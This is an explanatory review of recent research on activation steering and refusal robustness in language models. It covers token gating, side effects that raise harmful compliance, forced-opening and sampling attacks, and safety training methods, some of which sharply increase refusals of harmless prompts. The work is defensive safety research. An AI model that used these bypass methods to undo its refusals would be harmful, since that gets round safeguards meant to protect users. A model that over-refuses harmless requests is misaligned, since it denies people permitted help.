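A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Steering adds a fixed vector to these numbers at one layer:

h′ₜ = hₜ + mₜ α v

Here hₜ is the internal state at position t, v is a direction of length 1 and α is the steering strength. The gate mₜ is 1 at positions where the software steers and 0 elsewhere. A common way to find v is to average the internal state over texts that show the desired behaviour, do the same for texts that lack it, and subtract one average from the other.

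Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) review the best-known steering methods in *A Coin Flip Per Token* and find that all of them steer at every generated token. This default needs no rule for choosing positions, and it pushes the model in the same direction throughout the reply.

The same steering strength can have very different effects depending on which tokens it is applied to. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports using maximum strengths on a Llama model of 80 for either the last prompt token alone or all output tokens, 5 for all prompt tokens, and 3 for the prompt and output together.

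Setting the gate to 0 doesn't fully restore the original model once steering has begun. The layers above the steered one store results for each token, and later tokens use those results through attention. A steered token can therefore change the distribution at a later position where the gate is 0, even if the visible text is the same. Such a position can still contribute to the damage formula, unlike an exempt position under a watermark.

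### Side effects of steering every token

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, steered Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it towards two harmless aims. To make the models refuse fewer harmless requests, they built a direction from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusing and a compliant opening. To get replies in JSON, a structured data format, they built a second direction by comparing the model's internal state with and without an instruction to use it. Both directions worked. In Gemma, the first cut refusals of harmless prompts from 18 to 1 per cent, and the second raised correctly formatted replies from 69 to 81 per cent.

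They then gave the models 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, in their original wording. Both directions increased harmful replies in all three models. The compliance direction raised the rate from 2 to 38.5 per cent in Llama-3-8B, and the JSON direction raised it from 0 to 11.5 per cent in Llama-2-7B. The JSON result is more surprising, because the compliance direction came from contrasting refusal with compliance. In a preliminary test, including harmful prompts in the data for the compliance direction reduced the side effect and kept the benefit.

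Xiong and colleagues used Qi and colleagues' token-by-token comparison to measure where steering changed the model's predictions. They compared the steered and original models on 125 harmful answers written by another model. The KL divergence was largest at the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off. They conclude that steering makes the model less likely to open with a refusal, and that the model then continues from a compliant opening.

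This fits the earlier evidence on refusal openings. But a safety-trained model already tends to continue a harmful answer once it has begun, so steering has less to change at later tokens. The researchers also didn't test steering that skipped the first tokens, which would have shown how much of the harm began there.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured side effects much more broadly, across 67 behaviours, from concision to refusal, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. About 50 of these could serve as steering targets in each model. The researchers steered towards each target at five strengths on up to 96 prompts, and a judge model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

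Depending on the model, 33 to 50 per cent of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. These figures cover the whole usable range of strengths, so a moderate setting would usually cause smaller changes. The judge's scores are also uncertain, since blind human ratings reproduced its ordering on only 4 of 15 main behaviours.

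Ong and colleagues found that the similarity between two steering directions poorly predicted their side effects. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. They also found no positive correlation between a direction's similarity to the model's refusal direction and its effect on refusals, although developers sometimes treat low similarity as a sign of safety. They steered every prompt and reply token and scored whole replies, so their results don't show which tokens caused the side effects.

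### A random fraction or an opening block

In July 2026, Eshraghi and colleagues compared steering every token with two simpler gates. One steers each token with probability p. The other chooses at random, once per reply, whether to steer an opening block of 32 or 64 tokens or leave the whole reply unsteered.

The researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to continue toxic passages less toxically and neutral sentences in a fearful or sad tone, and classifiers scored the results. They set each strength while steering every token, just below the point where text quality collapsed. The strengths for toxicity, fear and sadness were 2, 2.5 and 2 in Llama and 35, 30 and 35 in Gemma. They kept these fixed for the other gates. The table gives some of the results for Gemma.

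| Gate | Tokens steered | Fall in toxicity score | Rise in fear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| Random | 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| First 32 tokens | 27% | 0.230 | 0.070 |
| Random | 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| First 64 tokens | 53% | 0.232 | 0.135 |
| Random | 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

The two block rows come from settings with a 90 per cent chance of steering each reply. Extending the block from 32 to 64 tokens barely changed toxicity but almost doubled the effect on fear. Steering the opening therefore seems to produce most of the reduction in toxicity, while a fearful tone needs continued steering. Block steering also did slightly better than steering a similar share of tokens at random in three of the four comparisons here. The reported standard deviations were mostly 0.02 to 0.03, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

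The random results also give a rough idea of whether one token is decisive. If steering had to hit a single position to work, randomly steering half the tokens would achieve about half the full effect. If hitting any one of four positions were enough, it would achieve 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94 per cent. In Llama, it achieved more than 95 per cent of the full reduction in toxicity, so there seem to be several positions where steering can work. For fear in Gemma, the effect grew roughly in proportion to the number of steered tokens, as it would if each made a small contribution.

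Steering fewer tokens kept the output more fluent. In the toxicity test on Gemma, perplexity and repetition rose with the share of tokens steered, and steering every token produced some of the highest values of both. But steering fewer tokens also weakened the intended effect, and the best steering strength tended to rise as the share fell.

Position also matters in studies that steer for other purposes, and the best position depends on what the developer wants to change. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a single step to make it reason before answering school mathematics problems. Steering worked best at the earliest steps, and when it used a single internal feature, the benefit dropped sharply after the first step. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) found that the best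 position for changing verb tense and aspect was just before the verb, and that late or prolonged steering could make the text change topic or break down.

### Gates that respond to the text

The same group added entropy-based and other gates in *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, November 2026). They used the same models and tasks, with strengths of −35, 30 and 30 in Gemma and −4, 3 and 2.5 in Llama. The negative strengths push away from toxic text. They adjusted every gate to steer the same share of tokens, and the actual shares stayed within 4 percentage points of the target.

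The entropy gate steers where entropy is high, so it leaves the model's most confident predictions alone. An alignment gate instead steers where the internal state points least in the desired direction. The trajectory gate also takes recent tokens into account, and steers with probability

pₜ = p₀ + eₜ + 0.2 ēₜ, where ēₜ = 0.8 ēₜ₋₁ + 0.2 eₜ

Here eₜ is how far the current alignment falls short of a target, and ēₜ is a running average over roughly the last five tokens. The software keeps pₜ between 0 and 1 and adjusts p₀ to meet the overall share. A steady shortfall of 0.3 eventually raises the probability by 0.36, while one that alternates with an equal surplus raises it by at most about 0.31. The gate is therefore more likely to steer when alignment stays below the target for several tokens in a row.

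When the gates could steer only a small share of tokens, the alignment and trajectory gates changed behaviour two to three times as much as the random and entropy gates. The trajectory gate achieved 89 to 92 per cent of the full effect on emotion while steering about half the tokens. In a toxicity test on Gemma at the same share, random steering lowered the score by 0.12, a version that used only current alignment lowered it by 0.21, and the full trajectory gate, which also uses a memory of recent tokens, lowered it by 0.24. Most of the gain over random steering therefore came from current alignment.

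The random gate's result of 0.12 is about half the July result for the same model and strength. The replies in this test were at most half as long, and the researchers selected the toxic examples differently, so only comparisons within one experiment are reliable.

To measure how much steering harms ordinary writing, the researchers steered the models' answers to 200 everyday instructions. The table gives the perplexity of the answers. All the gates listed below "every token" steered about half the tokens.

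| Gate | Less toxicity, Gemma | Less toxicity, Llama | More fear, Gemma | More sadness, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.0 | 21.4 | 23.0 | 21.4 |
| Every token | 41.2 | 36.9 | 48.6 | 40.3 |
| Random | 30.2 | 27.8 | 33.1 | 30.2 |
| High entropy | 28.1 | 26.1 | 31.9 | 29.1 |
| Low alignment | 24.5 | 22.8 | 27.1 | 24.6 |
| Trajectory | 23.9 | 22.3 | 25.4 | 23.6 |

Judge models also rated answers worse when the software steered every token. In the Gemma toxicity test, GPT-5-mini chose the steered answer over the unsteered one 43 per cent of the time when the software steered every token, 50 per cent with random steering, 54 per cent with the entropy gate, 56 per cent with the trajectory gate and 57 per cent with the alignment gate.

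*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, September 2026) also supports using gates that respond to content. Two such gates reduced toxicity with less loss of fluency than steering every token. The researchers improved the results further by also choosing which individual numbers in the internal state to change. With a limit on how much capability the model could lose, this lowered Gemma-3-4B's toxicity rate to 0.48 per cent, compared with 3.52 per cent for the better of the two original gates and 6.52 per cent without steering.

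These three studies tested toxicity, emotion and the removal of chosen concepts, plus fluency and general ability, but not refusals of harmful requests or the accuracy of factual answers. A refusal or a factual answer such as a date may depend on a single token, whereas a toxic continuation can become milder gradually over many tokens.

### The one-token delay

An entropy gate at a middle layer has to be set before the remaining layers run, but the model produces the next-token distribution only after the last layer. To avoid running the model twice, Eshraghi and colleagues used the entropy from the previous step.

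The delay can make the gate miss the uncertain tokens. In the earlier example, "The capital of Myanmar is Naypyidaw", a gate with an entropy threshold of 0.5 nats should act at the uncertain tokens "The" and "Nay". With a one-token delay, it acts at "capital" and "py" instead. At "Nay", the gate uses the entropy of 0.03 from "is" and does nothing. The delay matters less in free writing, where entropy can stay high for several tokens in a row.

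At the first token of a reply, the gate has no entropy from an earlier reply token to use. It could use the entropy of the distribution that predicted the end of the prompt, but chat prompts usually end with fixed control tokens, so that entropy gives little information about the reply. The software therefore has to use a default, and the gate can't respond to uncertainty at the first word of a refusal or in a one-token answer.

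Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, demonstrate this limit in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images. Their gate steers when the internal state seems poorly grounded in the image, and is more likely to do so if entropy was high at the previous token. The first token has no previous token, so they set its entropy value to zero. Changing the weight given to entropy moved the share of steered steps from 20.8 to 75.8 per cent but didn't change accuracy at the first token of yes-or-no answers.

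Entropy did help with longer image descriptions. Without steering, 53 per cent of captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. The grounding gate with a fixed threshold cut this to 32 per cent, and adding entropy cut it to 29 per cent. Part of the improvement came from steering more often, since a fixed threshold that steered equally often reached 30.5 per cent. This evidence on truthfulness covers only objects in images, and entropy was added to a content-based gate rather than used alone.

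*See Only When Needed* (2026), which also studies image descriptions, avoids the delay by applying the model's output layer to the internal state at an intermediate layer. The gate can immediately use the entropy of the resulting next-token distribution, but this distribution may differ from the final one. In the earlier test of Llama refusals, "sorry" became the top prediction only after layer 18, so a gate at that layer could have measured uncertainty among words that later layers would make unlikely.

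### Entropy compared with random choice

When Eshraghi and colleagues allowed only a small share of tokens to be steered, entropy gating was no better than random gating at changing toxicity and emotion. Entropy gating did preserve fluency slightly better. With half the tokens steered, perplexity rose 12 to 29 per cent less with the entropy gate than with the random gate, and 75 to 88 per cent less with the trajectory gate. The entropy gate's advantage appeared in all four tests but was smaller than the reported standard deviations.

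If steering low-entropy tokens caused most of the damage to fluency, leaving them alone should have helped much more. The delay weakens this test, because the gate often spared the token after a confident one instead of the confident token itself. None of these studies tested the opposite gate, which would steer only low-entropy tokens. The results still count against entropy as a practical guide for steering at a middle layer. The choice of tokens still seems to matter, because alignment worked much better on the same share of tokens.

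Entropy did better in the study that introduced this gate, *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The method changes the next-token distribution directly, using a second model that estimates how good the finished reply will be. The study compared choosing tokens at random, in an opening window, by entropy and by a measure based on attention, on 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. A reward model scored the replies of Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, and the entropy gate gave the most reliable results. According to *A Coin Flip Per Token*, the opening window was competitive on the harmful requests when the gates acted on few tokens, but did worse on the ordinary instructions.

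Two differences could explain why entropy worked better here. Hu and colleagues intervene after the last layer, so their gate uses the current token's entropy with no delay. Their method also reweights the model's own candidates, which usually changes little at confident positions, so skipping those positions loses little of the effect. A vector added at a middle layer can still influence later tokens through the stored internal states, even if the current prediction is too confident to change. Because this experiment used harmful requests, it is more relevant to refusals than the toxicity tests, but it measured reward scores, not how often the models refused.

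### Steering towards honesty

The closest test of truthfulness in text comes from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026). The researchers instructed Llama-3.3-70B to hide its own mistakes, then steered it towards honesty. They compared steering every token equally with two methods that steer only tokens whose internal state falls on the dishonest side of a boundary. One method moves the state to a fixed target on the honest side. The other reflects it across the boundary, so the most dishonest states move furthest.

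All three methods restored much of the model's honesty, but equal steering lowered its scores on all three tests of general ability and produced the most repetition in long conversations. The reflecting method preserved ability best. The fixed-target method reduced Llama's ability because the internal states for many neutral tokens fell near the boundary or on the dishonest side of it, so the gate steered ordinary text as well. The selective methods vary both which tokens they steer and how strongly they steer each one, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

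On MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the honesty score rose from 53.6 to 81.2 per cent with the fixed target and to 75.5 per cent with reflection. The score doesn't measure factual accuracy, because an honest model can still hold a false belief. Herbster and colleagues leave tests on refusal to future work.

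## Training on the tokens that decide a refusal

Developers can train refusals to be more robust in two opposite ways. They can protect the few opening tokens that decide a refusal, so that later changes to the model don't affect them, or they can train the model so that no single token decides the outcome. In the damage formula, protecting a token reduces the shift at that position, and spreading the decision over more tokens reduces the stakes at each one.

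### Holding the first five tokens in place

Fine-tuning a chat model for a new task can weaken its refusals, even when the training examples are harmless. To see where in a reply the change occurs, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples and compared it with the original model after a few training steps. The two models' predictions differed much more at the first few tokens than at later ones. The original model assigns very little probability to a compliant opening, so the loss and the gradient are largest at those tokens. The researchers suggest that the early tokens also matter when the data is harmless, but this measurement used harmful data.

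Their remedy is a fine-tuning objective that resists change most strongly at the opening. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the sum of −log q(yₜ|sₜ), where q is the model in training, yₜ is the token at position t of the training example and sₜ is the prefix before it. The new objective also uses p, the original model:

loss = −Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log [q(yₜ|sₜ) / p(yₜ|sₜ)])

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and βₜ sets the strength of the constraint at each position. The gradient for each token is the ordinary one multiplied by a weight,

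wₜ = 2 / (1 + r^βₜ)

where r is the token's current probability divided by its original probability. At the start r is 1 and the weight is 1, so training begins normally. As a token becomes more probable its weight shrinks, and it shrinks faster when β is large. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones.

| Increase in the token's probability | Weight at token 1 | Weight at tokens 2 to 5 | Weight from token 6 |
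|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 10 times | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 times | 0.06 | 0.000002 | 0.67 |

The constraint is strongest for tokens to which the original model gave very low probability. If a token starts with probability 0.5, that probability can at most double, so the token's weight never falls below 0.40. A compliant opening with probability 0.0001 would have to become thousands of times more probable to replace a refusal, and its weight falls almost to zero long before that. The objective selects tokens by their position in the reply, but within the first five it mainly preserves confident predictions.

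The next table compares ordinary and constrained fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat on three harmless tasks. The original model gave harmful replies to 1.5 per cent of the test requests.

| Task | Harmful replies, ordinary | Harmful replies, constrained | Task score before training | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising chats | 23.4% | 3.2% | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
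| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

In mathematics, Llama gained about a quarter less from training with the constraint than without it. The constraint lowered Gemma-7B's scores by at most 0.6 points on any of the three tasks, but ordinary fine-tuning had hardly affected that model's safety.

The effect was much larger on harmful data. In three tests on each model, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmful replies to between 80 and 91 per cent, while the constraint held it to between 2 and 11 per cent. This is strong evidence that holding the opening in place preserves most refusals, because the constraint leaves tokens after the fifth almost free to change. The figures leave out milder failures, since the judge counted only replies with the highest harm score. The method also requires control over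 the training, which a company keeps if it offers fine-tuning as a service but loses if it publishes an open model.

### A loss on fifty safety tokens

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) restrict safety training to particular words instead of particular positions. They first build a "teacher" by steering the model towards refusal at every token, which makes it refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The teacher then generates the first few tokens of replies to 160 harmless instructions. At each step, they compare the teacher's token probabilities with the original model's and record the 200 tokens whose probabilities rose by the largest factor. The 50 tokens recorded most often become the safety tokens.

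The model in training then writes its own replies to 100 harmful requests. At every position, the loss compares its probabilities q with the teacher's probabilities u, but only for the set S of safety tokens:

loss = Σ q(v) log [q(v) / u(v)], summed over v in S

This sum isn't a true KL divergence, because the 50 probabilities don't add up to 1. Each term is smallest when q is 1/e (about 37 per cent) of u, so the loss as written doesn't train the model to fully copy the teacher's refusals. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 cut harmful replies further in three of the four models tested, but lowered general ability in all of them, by up to 4.8 points.

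Without rescaling, the average share of harmful replies over seven benchmarks fell from 4.6 to 1.5 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.9 to 0.9 per cent in Qwen3-4B. Two Llama models improved less, from 5.3 to 4.1 per cent and from 3.8 to 3.5 per cent. Average scores on five tests of general ability changed by less than one point in every model. Scores in mathematics and programming were 0.4 to 3.9 points lower when the researchers applied the loss to the whole vocabulary instead of a few tokens, so restricting the loss helps to preserve ability.

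The chosen tokens depend heavily on how many tokens the teacher writes. When it wrote one, the list for Qwen2.5-7B consisted of openers such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". When it wrote seven, words that give a reason for refusing, such as "illegal" and "harmful", rose to the top. The procedure can also fail badly. When the unsteered Llama-3-8B wrote the replies used for selection, the list filled with line breaks, and harmful replies on one benchmark rose from 1 to 75 per cent after training.

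The training may also make a model refuse harmless requests, because the teacher refuses everything. None of the 12 benchmarks is designed to detect such false refusals. Qwen2.5-7B's score on AlpacaEval, which rates replies to ordinary instructions, fell by two points.

### Replies that turn back to refusal

Qi and colleagues also tried the opposite strategy of teaching a model to refuse after it has begun to comply. Each training example starts with a harmful request and the first k tokens of a harmful answer, then switches to a refusal. The model learns to predict only the refusal. In half the examples k is zero, which makes them ordinary refusals, and in the rest it is a random number from 1 to 100. The researchers used 256 harmful requests with Llama-2-7B-Chat, and mixed in harmless instructions paired with the model's own earlier replies to preserve its normal behaviour.

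This recovery training raised the KL divergence from the base model at later tokens of harmful answers, where the original safety training had changed little. It also made the rest of an answer depend much less on its opening. After five forced tokens of a harmful answer, the original model gave a harmful reply 42.1 per cent of the time and the retrained model 2.8 per cent. After 40 forced tokens, the rates were 57.0 and 4.5 per cent. General helpfulness fell slightly, with the model's AlpacaEval win rate against an older model dropping from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. Later fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the retrained model's safety less than the original model's, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo it.

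Training that concentrates on the first tokens of a reply can also teach a model to resist forced openings, as Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. Their teacher is a frozen copy of the model with a safety instruction added to its prompt. The model in training writes a reply without the instruction, and the loss measures how much its prediction for each token differs from the teacher's. In 500 replies by Qwen3-0.6B to harmful requests, the difference peaked within the first ten tokens and faded after about the thirtieth. It was largest for tokens such as "Sure" and "Here", which begin a compliant reply.

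The researchers compared this method with ThinkSafe, which fine-tunes a model on a fixed set of its own safe replies. Forced openings succeeded less often against the new method in all five reasoning models. The success rate fell from 14.3 to 3.6 per cent in the weakest DeepSeek model and from 8.2 to 0.4 per cent in a larger one. But the new method did worse than ThinkSafe in three of the five models against an attacker that kept rewriting its prompt in response to the model's replies.

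A likely reason for the gain is that the untrained models often comply with harmful requests, so their own replies contain many bad starts for the teacher to correct. Recovery training supplies such starts artificially. Both methods give the model practice at recovering from a bad start, which may matter more than how evenly the training changes the reply.

### Change along the whole reply

*SAVeR²* trains reasoning models to assess a request's safety while they think. A grader model scores each reply on whether the reasoning assesses safety, whether any of the text is harmful, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer offers useful help. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce replies that score higher.

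To protect ordinary reasoning, the method compares the safety gradient g with the gradient h from mathematics, programming and other tasks. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, it removes the conflicting part of g:

g′ = g − [(g·h) / (h·h)] h

For example, if h is (1, 0) and g is (−1, 2), the corrected gradient is (0, 2). The safety update then no longer opposes the reasoning update, at least for small steps.

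Safety training raised the share of safe replies to StrongREJECT requests from 52 to 99 per cent in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Average performance on five tests of general ability fell by 0.7 points, but rose slightly in a smaller model and a larger one. Over-refusal worsened much more, with the share of harmless prompts refused across three tests rising from 5 to 48 per cent. Adding harmless but risky-sounding prompts to the training data reduced this to 22 per cent but also lowered the average safety score from 99 to 96 per cent.

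On safety data, the KL divergence from the original model stayed high throughout the reply instead of peaking at the opening as it usually does, while on general data it stayed low. But KL divergence measures how much training changed the model's predictions at each token, not how much each token affects whether the model refuses. A model that has learned a new format for its reasoning will differ from the original throughout, even if one sentence still determines whether it refuses. To show that the decision had come to depend on tokens throughout the reply, researchers would have to replace tokens at different positions and count the refusals.

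### Moving the decision to an explicit label

*ShallowDefend* still concentrates the decision to refuse, but in a label that software can check. Before each reply, the model writes a line about the user's intent and then the label, either COMPLY or REFUSE. During training, the model earns a reward if its final label correctly reflects whether the conversation is harmful or harmless, which is known in advance, and a reply follows. In half of the training conversations, a harmful request emerges over several turns. The other half are harmless.

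The table shows, in percentages, the effect of the format alone and of the format with training. The safety figure is an average over five tests of multi-turn attacks. XSB is another test of over-refusal.

| Model and stage | Safe replies | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Harmless XSB prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, format only | 66.3 | 8.0 | 33.8 |
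| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 90.4 | 20.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, format only | 71.8 | 14.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 93.4 | 26.4 | 56.8 |

Both trained models refused more than half of the harmless XSB prompts. Their scores on six tests of general ability changed by at most half a point, but those tests bypassed the chat format, so the models never wrote an assessment or a label. In conversation, Llama's quality score fell from 6.20 to 5.86 out of 10, while Qwen's rose from 6.08 to 7.36.

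The paper also reports that the KL divergence between the trained model and the format-only model rose during the assessment, peaked near the label and then fell. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers measured the divergence on the original model's replies, which contain no assessment or label, and took the label's usual position from other replies.

The direct interventions are more convincing. In 104 multi-turn attacks, forcing the label REFUSE made every reply safe, even from untrained models. Forcing COMPLY made the untrained models' safety collapse, so the label was decisive for them. The trained models stayed much safer after a forced COMPLY, and one version of Llama was about as safe as when it chose its own label. Training had therefore made the rest of the reply safer as well. In a separate ablation on Llama, removing the label reduced safety more than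 any other change, whereas removing the assessment mostly made the model refuse more harmless requests.

### How refusals in the training data are worded

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim found that stock refusal statements in the training data make a model more certain of its opening words and more likely to refuse by mistake. They also varied the statement's position and wording and how detailed the reasons were. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

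| Form of the refusals in training | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Harmful requests answered, AdvBench | Harmful requests answered, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Statement alone | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Statement in 15 wordings, then reasons | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| Statement in the middle of the reasons | 58% | 3% | 3% |
| Reasons that don't name the request | 66% | 3% | 2% |
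| Reasons alone, as originally written | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the request | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Varying the wording removed half of the gap between stock statements and reasons alone, with no measured loss of safety. Reasons that name the requested action reduced false refusals the most, but the model also answered slightly more harmful requests. Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern. It answered 49 per cent of the harmless questions after training with the stock statement and 83 per cent with reasons that named the request.

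Two further experiments tested whether the stock statement makes the model react to single alarming words. In the first, the researchers removed words from 79 XSTest questions and measured how the first-token entropy changed. In the model trained on stock statements, an isolated risky word had the main influence in 61 per cent of questions. In the model trained on reasons alone, meaningful parts of the question had the main influence in 99 per cent.

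The second experiment added the statement only to refusals of requests that contained one chosen word. When that word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88 to 72 per cent, and the shares for the other words mostly changed little. But the share for "money" fell from 60 to 42 per cent whichever other word the researchers chose, and to 36 per cent when they chose "money" itself.

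Removing the stock statement didn't make the models easier to trick. On four tests with adversarial prompts, Llama answered 20 per cent of harmful requests after training on reasons alone and 21 per cent after training with the statement. Average scores on six tests of general ability were 53.3 and 54.1 per cent, respectively.

### Forced openings and random disturbance

A forced opening tests only the stakes. The damage from random disturbance also depends on how often the model gets into a bad position. Lower stakes should help in both cases. Suppose 1 per cent of replies to harmful requests begin with a harmful five-token opening. At the rates Qi and colleagues measured, 0.42 per cent of all replies to such requests would be harmful in the original model and 0.03 per cent after recovery training.

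They also tested random disturbance, using an attack that samples replies at many settings of temperature and truncation. Recovery training cut the attack's success rate from 54.9 to 11.3 per cent on one benchmark and from 84.3 to 1.0 per cent on another, so it protects against more than forced openings. It isn't clear how much of this gain came from the ability to turn back, because half of the safety examples were ordinary refusals, which could have made the opening of a refusal more certain.

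The sampling test in *ShallowDefend* suggests that training made the models more certain of the label. The test used 12 samples at different settings for each of 104 direct harmful requests. In the untrained Llama model, a few samples switched from REFUSE to COMPLY, and about two-thirds of those led to harmful replies. The trained models almost never switched to COMPLY. The label had become a low-entropy position that random sampling seldom changed, as the low-entropy claim predicts for plainly harmful requests. The test did not include borderline requests, where random changes reverse the most outcomes.

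The same models did less well when the researchers fixed the label REFUSE and then inserted the first tokens of a harmful answer after it. The trained Llama model stayed safe after a few such tokens but gradually became less safe as the number grew. The trained Qwen model did only slightly better than the untrained one. So a model can resist random sampling almost perfectly and still fail when someone else writes part of its reply.

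The other studies provide less evidence on random disturbance. Fu and colleagues tested forced openings but measured ordinary safety with greedy decoding, as did *Refuse without Refusal*. In a mild test of random sampling, Li and colleagues found that *SafeSteer* had the lowest rate of harmful replies on both Qwen models at temperature 1, as it did at 0. The attacks in *SAVeR²* alter the prompt, and one tests a forced opening only indirectly, by searching for text that makes a compliant opening more likely.

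Neither of the two sampling tests used a watermark or activation steering. These interventions would continue to act after a bad start, including at the tokens where the model has to return to refusing. A model that recovers well from a single unlucky token may recover less well from an intervention that affects every token.

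## Testing models at the tokens that matter

Some of the training studies judged ordinary safety from one greedy reply to each prompt. This shows what a model usually does but is unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in a hundred samples. Testers can look for rare failures by sampling many more replies. They can also measure probabilities at the positions that determine the outcome, which takes much less compute but can miss what happens later in the reply.

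### What a single reply can miss

If a prompt produces a failure with probability f, the chance of at least one failure in n independent replies is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 1 per cent, that chance is about 10 per cent for ten replies, 63 per cent for a hundred and 95 per cent for 299.

The same arithmetic gives an upper bound on the failure rate f when a test finds no failures. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which n replies would contain no failures only 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly f = 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in 300 replies can rule out rates above about 1 per cent, and ruling out rates above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 replies. The replies have to be independent, so repeating a greedy reply adds almost no information, and neither does repeating a watermarked reply if the watermark always returns the same text.

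Sampling one reply to each of 300 prompts measures the average failure rate, but not how the risk is spread across prompts. Three failures could come from three prompts that always fail, or from a 1 per cent risk on every prompt. In the second case, a user who tried any one of the prompts a hundred times would probably get past the refusal.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, compared the two kinds of test on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks. For each request, they generated one greedy reply and 10,000 samples at temperature 1, and used a judge model to classify the replies as harmful or not.

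| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Mistakes by the judge could inflate the last column. If it wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, a request that the model always refused would still have a 63 per cent chance of at least one flag. Olmo-3's low total suggests that the judge erred less often than that, at least on that model's refusals.

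Finding out how a model usually responds takes far fewer samples than detecting a rare failure. In *The Instability of Safety*, 18 to 28 per cent of prompts, depending on the model, changed label at least once in 20 replies at four temperatures. For Llama-3.1-8B, one reply matched the verdict from many samples 98.7 per cent of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1. The paper recommends one reply for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and ten when a test combines several temperatures. Ten replies would still miss a failure that occurs 1 per cent of the time in about nine out of ten tests.

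### Reading a small probability directly

Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with "I" 99.9 per cent of the time, usually to refuse, and with a compliant opening the other 0.1 per cent. A tester would have to sample about 100,000 replies to estimate the 0.1 per cent figure with a standard error of 10 per cent of its value. A single forward pass gives the exact figure because it calculates the whole next-token distribution.

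The reading supplies only part of the risk, which is

risk at s = Σₐ p(a|s) F(sa)

Here p(a|s) is the probability of token a after prefix s, and F(sa) is the chance that the reply fails once a is in the prefix. A single forward pass gives p for every token, but measuring F requires more than that pass. Suppose 0.1 per cent of replies have compliant openings and nearly all the others begin with "I". If a quarter of the replies with compliant openings are harmful, they add 0.025 per cent to the failure rate. If 0.2 per cent of the replies that begin with "I" are also harmful, they add about 0.2 per cent, eight times as much. A tester who took the 0.1 per cent probability of a compliant opening as the risk would overstate the first contribution and omit the second.

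Sampling separately from each opening partly corrects this. The tester can force the compliant openings in proportion to their probabilities, generate 100 continuations and multiply the share that fail by 0.001, the combined probability of those openings. Ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 replies to produce as many compliant openings. Forcing the opening doesn't help with replies that begin with "I", because the model already writes them almost every time. If 300 of them contain no failure, the upper bound on their contribution to the failure rate is still about 1 per cent.

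The probabilities also have to come from the distribution the software samples from, after any steering, watermark, temperature and truncation are applied. If the compliant opening is a single token, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases its probability from 0.1 per cent to about 3 per cent, while a top-p rule of 0.95 removes it at temperature 1.

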